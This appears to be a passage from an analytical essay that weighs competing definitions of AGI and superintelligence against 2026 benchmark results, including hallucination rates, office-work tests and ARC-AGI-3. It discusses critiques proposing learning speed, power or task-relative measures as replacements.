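Expert-level work also requires knowing when one doesn't know, and here the leading models differ enormously. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, up from 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50% in late October, Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% and Gemini 4 Argon's was 4%. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers among the other 40, and a rate of 4% means one or two.

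The low rates show that frequent guessing isn't an inherent limit of current AI. But a model that refused every question would score zero, so a low rate isn't proof of knowledge. Companies can also publish much lower figures for the same model by measuring something else. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% about three hours later.

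Results on office work are similarly mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly perfect scores in mathematics and physics, completed 72.6% of the work in OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx's 206 professional tasks in eleven fields, but called it bad at software engineering. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same model as able to solve extremely hard problems but bad at working out what the user wants.

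The most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an employee. Epoch is one small research organisation and may be an unusually demanding employer, but an expert-level general system would have to satisfy demanding employers too.

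### Superintelligent before generally intelligent

These systems are far from the evenly skilled test case, and the definitions disagree about them accordingly.

| Definition | Do the best systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998): much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | No, because there are too many fields in which they are no better than professionals |
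| DeepMind scale (2023): better than all humans at most cognitive tasks | No as general systems, but yes as narrow ones in some areas of mathematics |
| Genewein and colleagues: better than tens of thousands of experts on virtually all tasks | No, though they have solved single problems that defeated whole research fields |
| Microsoft: a superintelligence in one domain | Yes in mathematics, where they have gone well past expert level |
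| S. 2938: matches humans across most domains, works autonomously and might escape control | Arguably, if "human" means an average adult |
| LEAP's AGI: better than a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | No |

The same systems can therefore count as superintelligent under a U.S. Senate bill and fall short of AGI as a panel of forecasters defines it. Writers usually treat AGI as an earlier stage than superintelligence, but that order holds only if both terms use the same comparison class and breadth. An uneven system will qualify early under a definition that tolerates weak fields and very late under one that requires it to pass in every field, perhaps after it has transformed several professions.

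Some researchers conclude that these words do more harm than good. They propose different replacements, and their reasons don't all apply equally to "superintelligence".

### Learning speed instead of generality

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv argue that people only seem general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and people then defined "general" as whatever humans can do.

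Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain can't do everything well, but like a general-purpose computer, it could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that within real limits a person can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims seem true. The two sides disagree about whether "general" describes what a mind could do in principle or what it can do in a lifetime.

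The paper's case for specialised AI relies partly on the "no free lunch" theorem. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well, so one method can beat another only on particular kinds of problem. But that average includes an enormous number of problems with no pattern, which nobody needs to solve, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. In the physics test, general-purpose models running in ordinary coding tools solved nearly everything across eleven areas, of which any one physicist could have attempted only a few. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that large models often specialise internally, sending different tasks to different parts of the network. They may be right, but a system that specialises internally can still be general from its users' point of view.

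They would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, an AI capable of "adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and of learning useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast it learns something new, since nobody could test every skill separately. This measure is useful for uneven systems because a weakness in one field matters much less if the system can master that field in an afternoon.

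ARC-AGI-3 is probably the closest existing test of that kind. With OpenAI's adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average. By that measure, AI already learns unfamiliar games faster than a typical person. But the measure leaves out computing, which was expensive, and the best human testers are much better than the median.

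The new definition also keeps most of the old difficulties. "Exceed humans" still leaves open which humans to compare against and by what margin, and "any task" requires great breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined which tasks outside the human range are useful. Their main objection is that definitions of AGI assume a generality that humans don't have. This objection is much weaker against "superintelligence", because Bostrom's definition compares machines with people in the fields people care about, and it works equally well if humans are narrow.

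### Power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology. On this view, AI's place above humans on a scale of intelligence is a poor guide to what it could do to them, and the sensible aim is to limit the power people give it.

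They also doubt that AI can far surpass people in some of the fields that worry others most. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It is possible to play chess far better than the best human, but there may be very little room to improve on the best human forecasters, because much of the error in forecasting comes from the world being unpredictable.

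A common scoring rule for forecasts shows how this could work. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If the event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), and a decent human forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. No intelligence could "greatly exceed" that human on this question, because the best possible expected score is only 0.01 better. If many important fields are like this, a definition that requires a large margin in every field may be impossible to meet, however capable the AI is.

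The disagreement is about how much of the 0.21 score is unavoidable. The 70% is the chance given what good forecasters know. Someone who had read every local newspaper and company filing might see that the true chance was 95%, and would then expect a score of about 0.05. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that most such information is noise, which is an empirical question. A system with only a small advantage per forecast could still do harm. For example, an AI only as persuasive as a good salesperson could talk to ten million people at once. This is a point about power, and it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view well.

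The proofs of 2026 show that some intellectual work leaves as much room to surpass the best human as chess does. Narayanan and Kapoor might put mathematics in the same category as chess, since a computer can check every step and no outside event can change the answer. That defence is reasonable, but they would be conceding quite a lot, because mathematics underlies cryptography, engineering and the design of AI.

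Power would be an awkward replacement for intelligence because it depends on permissions as well as ability. A very capable system on a disconnected computer has almost no power, while a mediocre one that runs a national electricity grid has a great deal. A regulator needs to know about both systems. To know what the first could do if someone connected it, the regulator would have to assess its ability, whatever term is used for that.

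### A level with no fixed reference

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a more formal version of the complaint that people differ too much for there to be one "human level". There is also no standard list of human tasks and no standard way to add up scores on them. Majumdar calls a claim of AGI "not false but undefined" unless it names a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of computing, time and other resources.

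Two of Majumdar's measures show what this means for an uneven system: its average score over the tasks, and the highest score it reaches on all but a share *δ* of them. Suppose a system scores 0.95 on 90% of tasks and 0.20 on the rest.

| Measure | Score | Score if the weak tasks become 11% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.875 | 0.868 |
| Score reached on all but 10% of tasks | 0.95 | 0.20 |
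| Score reached on all but 5% of tasks | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Changing the mix of tasks by one percentage point takes the second measure from excellent to terrible. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in how often tasks come up can disqualify a system as an AGI. In practice, two honest testers could reach opposite verdicts because one included slightly more office work.

But the average hardly moved. The instability comes from applying a pass mark to a system that scores very close to it, as with a student who gets 49.9% in an exam. That is a good reason to publish the whole profile of scores, but a weaker one for giving up on the idea they measure. Some definitions also already specify much of what Majumdar wants specified. Genewein and colleagues fix the number of experts, the years they have and the level of technology (that of 2010), and the AI Futures Project fixes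 a population of test-takers and a list of jobs.

Majumdar also proves that no computer program can reliably certify AGI, even its own. The proof belongs to a family of results about what programs can decide about other programs. The same limit applies to much simpler properties, such as whether an arbitrary program always sorts a list correctly, yet programmers still test sorting programs and trust them. Similarly, an employer could give a system a year of accounts and learn a lot about whether it could do an accountant's job, although the test wouldn't certify that it could.

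### A vague word for a real difference

Many useful words have no sharp boundary. Doctors use slightly different thresholds for a fever, and the reading depends on where they put the thermometer, but nobody doubts that a patient at 41°C has one. "Superintelligence" also has clear cases. Nearly all definitions in use would include a system that easily beat every team of specialists at physics, law, surgical planning and diplomacy, and hardly any would include a pocket calculator.

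People also have practical reasons to name the difference between such a system and a competent professional. Another lawyer can check a competent lawyer's contract, but if an AI drafts contracts that no lawyer can follow, its client has to trust it, or trust another machine to check it. Mathematicians are already in a similar position with the computer-checked proof of the Boolean Pythagorean triples theorem, which is too long for anyone to read. A word for systems that put people in that position across most of their affairs is worth having, even if nobody can say exactly when it starts to apply.

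Vagueness is a much bigger problem in borderline cases, and the systems of late 2026 are borderline by several definitions. Clear cases wouldn't help a judge decide whether a company had broken a ban on superintelligence, or help an investor work out what a company meant when it used the word as a brand. Another term wouldn't help them much either. A ban on "superhuman adaptable" AI would have to specify whose learning speed counts, and a limit on "power" would have to specify power over what.
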